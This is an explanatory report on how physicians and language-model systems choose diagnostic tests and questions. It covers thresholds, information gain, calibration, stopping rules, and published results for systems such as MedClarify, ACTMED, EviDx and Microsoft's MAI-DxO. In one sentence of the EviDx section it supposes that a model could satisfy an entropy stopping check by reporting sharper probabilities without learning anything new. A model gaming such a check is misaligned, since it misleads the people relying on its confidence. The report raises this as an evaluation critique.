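Suppose the test for C has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and a test loss of 1. The testing threshold is then 3 ÷ 92, or about 3%, and the test-treatment threshold is 17 ÷ 28, or about 61%. The patient's 10% chance of C falls between them, so the physician should test. A positive result would raise the probability to 50%, above the 17% treatment threshold, and a negative one would lower it to about 1%, below the threshold. A riskier test with a loss of 5 would be worth doing only if the probability of C were between about 8% and 46%.

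The thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates of harm and benefit used to set them. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that researchers have not agreed on the best way to set a treatment threshold. The right threshold also depends on how ill the patient is, because withholding treatment does more harm when the illness is severe.

### Tests that work together, and diseases nobody listed

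These calculations consider only the next test, so they can miss the value of a pair of tests. Suppose diseases D and E are equally likely, and each of two blood tests comes back high in half of the patients with either disease. The two results always match in D and always differ in E. Together, they show which disease the patient has, but either test alone has an information gain of 0, so a program looking one step ahead would never order it.

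Comparing whole sequences of tests would find such pairs, but Gorry found that it took too much computing. Searching further from a few promising tests is a reasonable compromise, although it would still miss a pair like this one if neither test looked promising by itself.

A program can also become overconfident if it counts related results separately, as INTERNIST-I did with the two bilirubin findings. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one positive result raised the probability of disease from 10% to 50%. A second positive from an equally good, independent test would raise it to 90%. But if both tests measure the same substance in the same blood sample, the probability should stay near 50%.

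To avoid this error, the program needs the probability of each result given both the disease and the other results, which requires much more data. For ten yes-or-no tests, a program that assumes independence needs ten numbers for each disease, while one that allows for every combination of results needs 1,023.

A different kind of error occurs when the patient's disease is not on the list, because entropy can fall to zero without anyone having considered that disease. Developers can reserve some probability for "something else", so that the listed diseases never add up to 100%. It is hard to decide how a finding should change that probability, since no one can say how often an unnamed disease causes a fever. Language models partly solve the problem because they can propose new diseases at any point.

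### MedClarify's question scores

All these formulas need probabilities, and language-model systems usually get them by asking the model. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this to choose which questions to ask a patient.

The language model first lists five candidate diseases and gives each a confidence score. It then writes several questions, each meant to count against the leading disease and in favour of a rival. It also writes an exploratory question, meant to bring up diseases not on the list. For each question, the program has the model redo the diagnosis twice, once supposing the answer is yes and once supposing it is no.

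The program scores each question on three criteria and asks the one with the highest total. Information gain makes up 50% of the score. Another 35% depends on how much the diseases suggested by a yes differ from those suggested by a no, so a question that separates heart disease from lung disease scores higher than one that separates two kinds of pneumonia. The remaining 15% depends on how broad a range of diseases the question keeps open.

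The information-gain part differs from the standard formula by giving yes and no equal weight, however likely each answer is. In the example with diseases A, B and C, this would raise the gain of the B test from 0.72 to 0.88 bits and that of the C test from 0.47 to 0.77 bits. Equal weighting therefore overstates the value of questions about unlikely diseases. This may sometimes help to catch a dangerous disease, but only by accident, because the score ignores how dangerous each disease is.

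After the patient answers, the program updates the old probabilities with Bayes' rule instead of taking new ones from the model. Wong and colleagues argue that a model asked for new probabilities each time tends to anchor on the same few details. Diseases added to the list later start with the average probability of those already on it, so they are not at a disadvantage.

Wong and colleagues tested the program on 469 written cases from three collections, mainly using Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. The program began with only the patient's basic details and main complaint. A second language model with access to the full case played the patient. The table shows how often the program's top diagnosis was correct.

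| Case collection | No questions | Ordinary questions | MedClarify | Full case, no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Image Challenge | 8.7% | 28.0% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| MediQ | 26.0% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| MedQA | 15.2% | 44.3% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

On average, MedClarify did 26.9 percentage points better than asking no questions and 5.7 points better than asking "ordinary questions", which came from the same model with instructions to rule out diseases but no scoring. So about four-fifths of the improvement came from asking questions at all. MedClarify also used Bayesian updating, and the comparison does not separate its effect from that of scoring. With the stronger model GPT-5.1, the advantage over ordinary questions on MediQ was only 2.3 points.

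In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest, caused by an inflamed pancreas. The ordinary questions were mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and the model diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify's questions about whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking alcohol led to the right diagnosis. But the simulated patients gave clear answers, which real patients often do not, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results look better than they would be in practice.

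### ACTMED's simulated test results

A blood test can have many results besides yes and no. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar present ACTMED, which uses a language model to simulate them. It considers one disease at a time. The model estimates the patient's risk of the disease, then invents ten plausible results for each available test and estimates the risk again after each one. ACTMED recommends the test whose results move the risk furthest on average. It measures each move with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

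KL = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of disease before the result and q is the probability after it. The program can also divide the average by each test's cost, although all tests cost the same in the experiments.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues preferred KL divergence to the fall in entropy because a result that raises a patient's risk from 10% to 60% is informative but increases entropy. On patients tested for hepatitis C, the KL version was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the entropy version.

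That gap is a warning sign, because the average KL divergence and the expected fall in entropy are always equal when the probabilities are consistent. Consistency requires the possible later risks, weighted by the chance of each result, to average out to the present risk. If one result would raise the risk, another must lower it. The model's estimates can break this rule. In an invented example in the paper, a patient has a 20% risk of kidney disease, which becomes 65% if creatinine, a waste product in the blood, is high and 22% if it is normal. Both later risks are above 20%, so someone who believed them should put the risk above 20% before doing the test.

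The main experiments used three public datasets. ACTMED could choose three tests per patient, and the researchers compared it with other ways of choosing three and with using every available result. These are the accuracies with GPT-4o:

| How the tests were chosen | Hepatitis C (112 people) | Diabetes (768 women) |
|---|---|---|
| ACTMED | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o chose directly | 72.9% | 55.0% |
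| Same three for everyone | 75.7% | 54.8% |
| At random | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| All results used | 80.7% | 59.2% |

The third dataset, on kidney disease, was too easy to separate the methods, since even random tests gave 99.5% accuracy.

The hepatitis result is good evidence that the calculation can improve on the model's own choice of tests. The diabetes result is much weaker than it looks, because about 65% of the women did not have diabetes, and answering "no" every time would have been right for all of them. Other tables in the paper give ACTMED's diabetes accuracy as 68.2%, which hardly changes the comparison.

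It is also surprising that using three tests gave more accurate diagnoses than using all of them. For diabetes, the model's probabilities seem to explain this. GPT-4o gave women without diabetes an average risk of 55%, above the 50% cut-off for a diagnosis. Using all the results ranked patients by risk slightly better than ACTMED did (0.815 against 0.803, where 1 is perfect), on a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. ACTMED was therefore more accurate because more of its estimates fell on the right side of 50%. For hepatitis, ACTMED did better on both measures.

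The method also needs a model whose simulated test results vary realistically. Llama-70B often produced the same value in all ten simulations, so the calculation ignored the effect of a surprising result. On hepatitis, Llama-70B's accuracy was 69.9% with ACTMED and 79.3% when it was given all the test results.

### Disagreement in place of probabilities

If a model's probabilities are unreliable, a system can choose questions without them. In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) built a program in which a language model diagnoses the same problem in two separate roles. In one role, the model interviews the user and forms its own diagnosis. In the other, it keeps a list of possible causes and weighs the user's answers against each. If the two diagnoses differ, the program looks for a question whose answer should depend on which one is right. If they agree, it looks for a rival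 explanation that no question has yet challenged.

The program diagnoses machines, not patients. In one example, a water pump sometimes fails to start. One role's hypothesis is a faulty pressure switch and the other's is a worn part in the motor's starting circuit, so the program's next question is whether the motor hums or stays silent when the pump fails to start. A hum means that power is reaching the motor, which makes the switch a less likely cause.

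Marozzo and Liò tested it on 100 solved problems from technical forums. An automatic grader, which gave partial credit for near misses, scored it 79.2 out of 100. The same model scored 72.8 when it asked questions without this structure. The uncertainty ranges overlap (72.7 to 83.7 and 66.8 to 79.8). The program also asked more questions, an average of 5.2 compared with 3.7.

They also removed parts of the program one at a time. The score fell to 74.0 without the step that challenges the leading explanation, to 76.5 without the ability to add new causes during the interview, and only to 78.5 without the numerical updating of each cause's weight. For this program, challenging the leading explanation and adding new causes mattered more than updating the weights.

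It is unknown whether that carries over to medicine. Relying on disagreement can also miss mistakes, because both roles run on the same language model and can make the same one. And disagreement over a trivial matter will prompt a question as readily as disagreement over something dangerous.

### When to stop

In principle, a physician or a program should stop when no remaining test, or combination of tests, is worth its cost. In the earlier example of diseases A, B and C, if each test costs the equivalent of 2 units of harm, the C test is worth doing. If it is negative, the probability of A is 78% and that of B is 22%. The B test would then save only 1.1 units of harm, less than its cost, so the right decision is to stop despite the 22% chance that the patient has B.

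A program might instead stop once its leading diagnosis reaches 85%. If it runs the B test first and the result is negative, A reaches 87.5% and the program stops, leaving a one in eight chance of C, which carries a penalty of 100 if missed. If it runs the C test first and the result is negative, A is still below 85%, so the program goes on to test for B, which does little harm. A confidence limit can therefore stop the search too early or too late, depending on which diseases remain.

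MedClarify stops when the probability of the leading disease passes 97%, when its lead over the second passes 85 percentage points, or after ten questions. It asked an average of 8.96 questions, so it usually came close to the ten-question limit.

ACTMED stops when no remaining test is expected to move the patient's risk far enough in relation to the 50% cut-off. At the strictest setting, it used an average of 2.27 tests per hepatitis patient instead of three, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. This stopping rule is closer to the threshold approach because it depends on whether a test could change the conclusion. But a fixed 50% cut-off is right only when missing the disease is as harmful as treating someone who doesn't have it.

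Neither rule checks how much of the available evidence the program has examined. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes such a check because a language model can state a high probability after reading very little about the patient. The program works through a patient's record one section at a time. When the model tries to finish, a separate check lets it stop only if the entropy of its diagnosis is low enough and it has opened enough of the record. The entropy limit loosens after five steps and the reading requirement after ten, so that a difficult case does not run forever.

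In one of their cases, a patient was bleeding from the gut because of a Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the small intestine present from birth. A scan for the pouch was negative, as it sometimes is in adults who have one. Without the check, a small model called Ministral 3 accepted the negative result and gave the wrong diagnosis. With the check, the model tried to finish at an entropy of 1.16 bits, after opening about a third of the record, but the program blocked it. After it read more of the record, its entropy fell to 0.88 bits and it gave the correct diagnosis.

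Across all the cases, the check had a small benefit. Zeng and colleagues ran seven models with and without it on 100 cases from each of three collections and scored both multiple-choice and free-text answers, which gave 42 comparisons. The check never lowered accuracy, and the median gain was 3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only four comparisons, when chance alone would produce about two.

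The check is also fairly crude. Opening an irrelevant section counts as much as opening the one with the decisive result. The entropy comes from probabilities the model itself reports, and its instructions include a warning that flat probabilities will prevent it from finishing. It could meet the entropy condition by reporting sharper probabilities without learning anything new. The reading requirement is harder to get around. It suits an existing record, where opening another section takes almost no effort, but applying it to new tests would reward ordering more of them whether or not the patient needed them.

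### If the probabilities are wrong

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the true probabilities of A, B and C are 70%, 20% and 10%, but the model states 95%, 4% and 1%. The test for C then appears to cut the expected loss from 1.2 to 0.2. If the test costs 2, the program will skip it, although it would actually reduce the expected loss by 10. Overconfidence in the leading disease is especially dangerous because it makes every rival seem too unlikely to be worth testing for. Underconfidence leads to unnecessary tests.

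Wong and colleagues argue that MedClarify's confidence scores need only rank the diseases correctly. That may be enough for deciding which diseases to ask about, but calculating information gain, stopping at 97% confidence and applying a treatment threshold all depend on the size of the scores. MedClarify did improve calibration, with an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 16 percentage points, compared with 37 for ordinary questions. But 16 points is still a large gap for a program that stops at 97% confidence.

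Some errors in a model's probabilities do no harm because they don't change the decision. In the earlier example of an imperfect test for C, testing was worthwhile at any probability between 3% and 61%. If the true probability were 10%, an estimate of 5% or 30% would still lead to the right choice, but an estimate of 1% would wrongly rule out testing. Poor calibration matters least for cheap tests for serious diseases, because they are worth doing over a wide range of probabilities.

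Developers can correct a model's probabilities by comparing them with confirmed diagnoses in earlier patients. Those patients need to resemble the ones the system will be used for, since a disease that is common in a hospital may be rare in a local clinic. Developers can also take a test's sensitivity and specificity from published studies instead of relying on the model's estimate of how a result should change the risk.

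Another safeguard would be to list the diseases that are most dangerous to miss and allow the program to stop only when the probability of each is below that disease's own testing threshold. MedClarify, ACTMED and EviDx do not do this. The program would still depend on estimated probabilities, but high confidence in a harmless diagnosis would no longer be enough to end the search.

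## How do language-model systems carry out the same steps?

A language model learns from text the kind of links between findings and diseases that INTERNIST-I's developers made by hand. It is trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing. Writers often mention chest pain, sweating and heart attacks together, so the model learns to link them. If a user describes a sweating 60-year-old smoker with pain in the middle of his chest, the model can name a heart attack immediately. This is much closer to a physician's pattern recognition than the lookup in the early programs. It also removes the obstacle that Pople thought had put physicians off those programs, because nobody has to choose the right group of diseases first.

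A language model compares candidate diseases in the text it writes, listing several and revising the list when it receives a new finding. To get a finding, it writes a question or orders a test, and software passes the request to a patient, a medical record or a laboratory. The reply becomes part of the text the model reads before its next step.

Language models often carry out these steps badly without guidance. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 222 cases worked through by MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, and found errors in 155. The model ordered tests that had little to do with the diseases it was considering, and it lost track of tests it had already ordered. It also kept its first diagnosis despite contrary results, or switched to an unrelated one. To reduce such errors, some developers write instructions that take an existing model through fixed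 steps, while others train the model further on diagnostic cases.

### Five physicians played by one model

An orchestrator is software that directs one or more language models through fixed roles or steps. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) instructs a single model to play five physicians discussing a case (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*).

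| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Rank the three most likely diseases and update their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Pick up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases |
| Dr. Challenger | Look for anchoring and contrary evidence, and propose tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggest cheaper tests that are just as informative, and veto expensive ones that are unlikely to help |
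| Dr. Checklist | Check that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent |

After the debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. It should commit only if its certainty is above a set level. Like INTERNIST-I, it uses the patient's history and physical examination before tests, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

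The panel can ask up to five questions or order up to three tests at once. Batching requests would spare a real patient repeated visits and blood samples, but the panel must choose every request in a batch before seeing any of the results. When Nori and colleagues limited the panel to one request at a time on 56 cases, its accuracy stayed the same and the average cost per case fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

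The study used published case files instead of real patients. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, provided findings from the case file only when the panel requested them. If the file did not contain the answer, the Gatekeeper generated a made-up one that fitted the case.

A transcript of one case shows how the ranking changes. A 63-year-old woman was breathless and swollen, and scans showed thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and main blood vessels. After 15 questions, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can cause such thickening. Erdheim-Chester disease, in which abnormal white blood cells invade the tissues, came second and lymphoma third. The panel ordered a cheap blood test for IgG4, an antibody that is often raised in IgG4-related disease. The level was normal, so that diagnosis dropped to third. The panel then ordered a tissue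 sample, a genetic test on it and X-rays of the leg bones. All three pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis.

The Gatekeeper had invented the IgG4 level, the tissue's appearance and the X-ray findings. Only the genetic result came from the real case. Physicians who checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies found none that revealed a diagnosis. But the Gatekeeper had access to the right answer in the file, and a model with that access may invent clearer results than a real patient would have had.

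### The patient who drank hand sanitiser

Nori and colleagues also compared the panel with the same model, OpenAI's o3 (released in 2025), working alone. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser and become intoxicated.

Used alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning as the explanation and ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG. Its final diagnosis was wrong, and the work-up cost $3,431.

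In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis noted that the timing meant considering poisons the patient could have encountered in hospital. Before ordering any tests, the panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, and the patient admitted it. The panel then ordered a blood test for toxic alcohols. It showed raised acetone, which the body makes from the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitisers. The panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

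The model had the necessary knowledge in both runs, but used it in time only when given the panel's instructions. This fits Croskerry's view that a deliberate check can correct a wrong first impression. The panel's question was also a good discriminating test, since it cost almost nothing and a yes would have been unlikely if an antibiotic were to blame. But Nori and colleagues picked the example from cases in which the panel and o3 alone had disagreed. The Gatekeeper also had the true answer on file, whereas a real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser.

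### Reasoning in words, with shared blind spots

Nori and colleagues describe Dr. Hypothesis as updating probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but the model does this in words, without a separate program to apply Bayes' rule. In the transcript of the woman with thickened tissue, the panel's list is ranked but has no numbers. Dr. Test-Chooser likewise doesn't calculate information gain when it judges which tests would distinguish the diseases. MedClarify, however, applies Bayes' rule outside the model.

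Working in words lets the model use knowledge that nobody has put into a table. For instance, a normal IgG4 level does not rule out IgG4-related disease, so the panel kept the disease on its list and had the tissue sample checked for it too. But nothing in this method prevents the model from counting related findings twice or from moving a disease much further up or down the list than the evidence justifies.

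Like the two roles in Marozzo and Liò's program, the five roles may make the same errors. Dr. Challenger can question a hasty conclusion, but if the model has never learned about a disease, no role can suggest it. A panel of real physicians is less prone to this problem because its members trained in different places and have seen different patients.

The same limit applies to the "ensemble" version of MAI-DxO, in which several panels work on a case separately and another panel chooses the final diagnosis. If each panel misses the diagnosis 20% of the time and the errors are independent, three panels will all miss it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the errors come from a gap in the model's knowledge, all three will miss it in 20% of cases. The real rate is probably between these two. The cost of an ensemble also includes every different test that any of its panels orders.

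### Putting a limit on cost

Nori and colleagues tested four other versions. One diagnoses from the opening description alone, and another can ask questions but not order tests. A third runs the full panel without a spending limit. In the fourth, "budgeted" version, a separate call to a language model estimates the price of each test and keeps a running total, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing their prices. Running the model costs only about 15 cents a case, so a longer debate saves money if it avoids even one scan.

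*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) explains that without cost limits, a system might order every possible test, regardless of expense, discomfort or delay. It describes MAI-DxO as a research demonstration that is not approved for clinical use.

Price is only a rough measure of a test's burden on a patient, since a cheap procedure can be painful or risky. The value of information also depends on the harm of missing a disease, but the budget counts only the price of tests. That harm affects which tests are requested only if the model's reasoning happens to include it.

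### AMIE and its management agent

The Gatekeeper replies to MAI-DxO in clinical language, but patients rarely talk that way. Google built its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) to question patients directly, at first by text chat. Before each reply, AMIE summarises what the patient has said, writes a differential diagnosis and notes missing information. It then drafts and revises its reply. Google trained the first version partly on simulated consultations in which language models played both patient and physician.

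A later version of AMIE also plans what happens after the diagnosis. It has two agents, which are language models with their own instructions and tasks. One talks to the patient, while the other works more slowly, consulting clinical guidelines and writing a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up. Google compared this version with 21 primary care physicians on 100 simulated cases, in which patient actors returned for several visits. Specialist physicians judged its management plans no worse overall than the primary care physicians' plans, and its choices of treatments and tests more precise. The primary care physicians had to consult by text chat, which most of them don't normally do, so the comparison may understate their ability. Google Research has since tried AMIE's text chats with real patients before urgent-care appointments, with a physician supervising live.

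### Talking and thinking at the same time

These steps are harder to carry out on a video call. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* explains that careful reasoning takes time, but pauses in the conversation damage the patient's trust. A single agent currently has to sacrifice either careful reasoning or the patient's trust.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, which divides the work between two agents. The Talker speaks with the patient and watches for visible signs such as laboured breathing. The Clinical Planner follows the conversation in the background and tracks the symptoms, the differential diagnosis and the remaining steps. It sends the Talker guidance, such as a question the Talker has missed or a movement the patient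 should try. In simulated calls, the system corrected a patient's inhaler technique and guided patients through shoulder movements to find an injured tendon.

Shah and colleagues tested the co-clinician on 20 scenarios, with ten resident physicians (doctors still in specialist training) acting as the patients. The co-clinician, the Talker without the Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a pool of three primary care physicians each handled 30 consultations. The consultations received general ratings, and each case also had its own checklist. For back pain, for example, the checklist required questions about fever, chills and intravenous drug use, which can point to an infection of the spine.

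The co-clinician did much better than the Talker alone, which is good evidence that the Planner helps. It also beat GPT-Realtime on all the general criteria. But the physicians did better overall on the case checklists. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, the co-clinician matched or beat the physicians on 68 of 140 aspects of the consultation. The physicians' lead was largest in catching warning signs and guiding physical examinations. On triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), Shah and colleagues found the co-clinician and the physicians about equal.

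The gap in warning signs is more important than it looks from the overall score, because these findings reveal a dangerous disease. Still, three physicians are too few to represent the profession. Resident physicians may also be easier to examine over video than ordinary patients, since residents already know how the examination should go.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) describes a video version of Google's AMIE that adds a third agent for perception. To reply quickly, the Talker processes only the last five seconds of video, so it could lose track of a cough from the start of the call. The Perception agent analyzes longer stretches and keeps a list of what it has detected in the video and audio. The Planner does its deeper reasoning at most once every ten seconds, so the Talker can briefly be working from an outdated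 plan.

Nagda and colleagues compared this system with ten primary care physicians on 100 scenarios played by 15 professional actors. Other physicians rated it as good as or better than the ten in history-taking, diagnosis, management, and physical observation and examination. The actors preferred the way it assessed and explained their conditions but preferred the physicians for rapport. The physicians had to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, which has no face, and this may have reduced their advantage in rapport.

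These results are much better than the co-clinician's three months earlier. But the two studies used different cases, physicians and actors, so they don't show whether the third agent caused the improvement. Actors can imitate a tremor but not jaundice, which also limits what either study could test.

### Training a model on diagnostic sequences

Most medical training material presents the complete case and then the answer, so a model trained on it gets little practice in deciding what information to seek. Hsu and colleagues aimed to provide that practice.

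One study used 2,896 published case reports. For each one, a language model separated the opening findings from the later test results. Two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Baichuan-M3, then tried to diagnose the patient step by step, seeing later test results only if they had ordered those tests. At each step they wrote a ranked differential diagnosis, stated the main remaining uncertainty and chose tests to resolve it.

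Hsu and colleagues then filtered these attempts using networks of known links between diseases and tests. They cut off the end of a sequence if the leading diagnosis became further from the correct one than the first guess had been. They also removed steps whose tests had no close link to the diseases that the model then added or dropped. This left 32,681 training examples.

They used the examples to train II-Medical-8B, a small medical model. A clinician who did not know which model had produced which work then assessed it on 100 difficult cases:

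| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 44% | 66% |
| Appropriate tests | 39.9% | 66.5% |
| Redundant tests | 49.1% | 18.4% |
| Tests in a good order | 22% | 49% |
| Safe tests | 89.6% | 89.0% |

Training greatly improved the choice of tests, but not their safety. The single clinician who did all the rating still judged about one test in nine unsafe. These figures therefore depend heavily on one person's judgement.

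Hsu and colleagues also trained the model on idealised sequences taken directly from the case reports, in which every test was available and informative. This worked no better than giving the untrained model structured instructions. The model learned to write in the right format but got stuck when a case did not go smoothly. It apparently needed training examples with unavailable tests, inconclusive results and changes of direction.

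Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, do without example sequences. Hospital records contain test results and a final diagnosis, but they do not show which order of tests would have been best. The researchers therefore trained one model to diagnose patients from full records, then used it to score tests for a second model, the planner:

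gain from a test = log p(true disease after the result) − log p(true disease before it)

preference for a test = exp(gain ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(gain ÷ τ)

The logarithms are natural, the sum covers every available test, and a smaller τ gives more weight to the best test. Suppose the true disease has a probability of 40%. Imaging would raise it to 80% and laboratory tests to 50%, while a physical examination would leave it unchanged. With τ = 1, the preferences are 47% for imaging, 29% for laboratory tests and 24% for the examination. Training adjusts the planner until its choices match such preferences. For a new patient, the planner must choose without knowing the true disease or the test results.

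Unlike information gain, this score rewards only movement towards the true disease, but it too ignores how dangerous each disease is.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on records of hospital patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder, or inflamed pouches in the bowel. The trained planner led to the correct diagnosis in 93.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% when the program picked tests at random. In one case, a planner trained without these preferences stopped after the laboratory tests and wrongly diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder. The full version went on to imaging and a physical examination and diagnosed the patient correctly.

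Learning to interpret results seems to have mattered more than learning to choose tests. Given all the information, the diagnosing model was right 76.9% of the time before training and 94.2% afterwards. The task was far easier than real practice because there were only four possible diseases and the planner chose from three broad categories (physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging). After a poor first choice, it had at most two categories left to try.

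Instructions have a practical advantage over training because developers can move them to a new model immediately. Nori and colleagues developed MAI-DxO mainly with GPT-4.1 and reported most of their results with o3. Microsoft's October 2026 version uses GPT-5 and scored 83.2% on difficult hospital cases, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). A specially trained model can be overtaken as other models improve. On the 300 rare-disease cases that Hsu and colleagues assembled, training raised their small model's score from 46% to 69%, but GPT-5.4 reached 82% without that training.

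## How accurate are these systems, and how much does the added structure contribute?

Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed more than 80% of a set of very hard hospital cases while choosing its own questions and tests. Most of that accuracy comes from the language model inside it. Its panel of five simulated physicians adds from almost nothing to about 22 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of case.

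### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

An exam question or vignette usually gives a model all the findings it needs, so a correct answer does not show whether the model would have requested them. Nori and colleagues built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) to test this. It contains 304 consecutive clinicopathological conference cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar caused by a rare tumour in a newborn.

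The diagnostician, either a program or a physician, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. Orders have to name a particular test, so "blood work" is too vague.

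The Gatekeeper, the language model that supplies findings from the case file, originally returned "Not Available" when the file did not contain a result. The published file mostly contains tests that the patient's real physicians thought worth doing, so a missing result hinted that the diagnostician had gone off course, even if the test was sensible. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper generate made-up results instead, without marking them as made up.

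Another language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or a 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the main disease is right but a minor detail is missing, so the patient's treatment would hardly change. A 3 means the general kind of disease is right but the cause or location is wrong, or the diagnostician has added an unrelated disease.

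The Judge ran on o3, which was also one of the models under test, so it might have favoured answers like its own. To check this, in-house physicians scored 112 diagnoses, half from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and half from human physicians. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those the Judge had marked a correct diagnosis as wrong, so the Judge probably did not inflate the scores much.

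SDBench also estimates the cost of each work-up. A language model matches every test to a standard American billing code, and the software looks up the code in a large US health system's 2023 price list. Each physician visit costs $300, however many questions the diagnostician asks, and ends when they order a test. Extra questions during a visit therefore add nothing to the estimate, so a system that asks thoroughly before testing will look economical.

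SDBench's accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, so missing a torn aorta lowers it as much as missing a harmless rash. The systems in earlier sections that choose tests by information gain also don't account for how serious a mistake is.

### The 2025 results

Nori and colleagues first reported results in 2025. They tested each model alone with a short set of instructions, and then inside MAI-DxO. They also recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, who had a median of 12 years' experience and used the same Gatekeeper through a text chat.

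| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no spending limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. The comparison slightly favours the physicians, because the models tended to do better on those 56 cases.

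The same 56 cases were also used to check whether the models were remembering answers from published cases they had read during training. Most of the 56 were published after the models' training data ended, and the developers did not run MAI-DxO on any of them until they had finished designing it. MAI-DxO did about as well on these cases as on the other 248, so remembered answers do not explain its score.

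With o3, the main benefit of the panel was lower cost. Without a spending limit, the panel was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than o3 alone, or about ten of the 304 cases. That difference was not statistically significant, but the 40% saving was. The version with several panels was significantly more accurate than o3 alone, at nearly the same cost.

For every 100 patients, the budgeted version would make about 80 correct diagnoses for $240,000, and the version with several panels would make 85 or 86 for $718,000. Each extra correct diagnosis therefore costs about $85,000. That might be reasonable for a curable cancer, but not for a condition that physicians would treat the same way without a diagnosis.

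Nori and colleagues found that the weaker models spent less partly because they considered fewer diseases, and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one. In the cases they read where o3 alone and the panel disagreed, o3 alone often seemed to anchor on its first impression. It ordered reasonable tests for the diseases on its list, but didn't look for the test that would distinguish between them at the lowest cost.

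### The 2026 results

The peer-reviewed study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, with MAI-DxO now running on GPT-5. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of the 304 NEJM cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, and on 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, compared with 46.8% for the physicians.

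These physicians could consult reference materials, including textbooks and the internet, as *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* explains. Physicians without these materials scored 22.3% on the NEJM cases, according to Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026). Headlines that called the system "four times" as accurate as physicians used that lower figure, as SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* points out. Compared with physicians who had references, MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate on the NEJM cases and 1.7 times on the emergency cases.

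The emergency cases are closer to ordinary hospital work. They come from *MIMIC-IV-ED*, a database of about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). *SDBench*, the benchmark's web page, describes their form as closer to hospital discharge summaries than to teaching cases (Nori, Daswani and colleagues).

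The physicians did 10.7 points better on these patients than on the NEJM cases, while MAI-DxO did 2.9 points worse, so its lead shrank from 47 points to 34. The lead is still very large, but the drop suggests that a system would have less of an advantage with more typical patients than it has on the NEJM cases. The advantage may be smaller still among people who visit a family doctor with a cough or a sore back, but SDBench has no such cases.

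### Separating the model from the orchestrator

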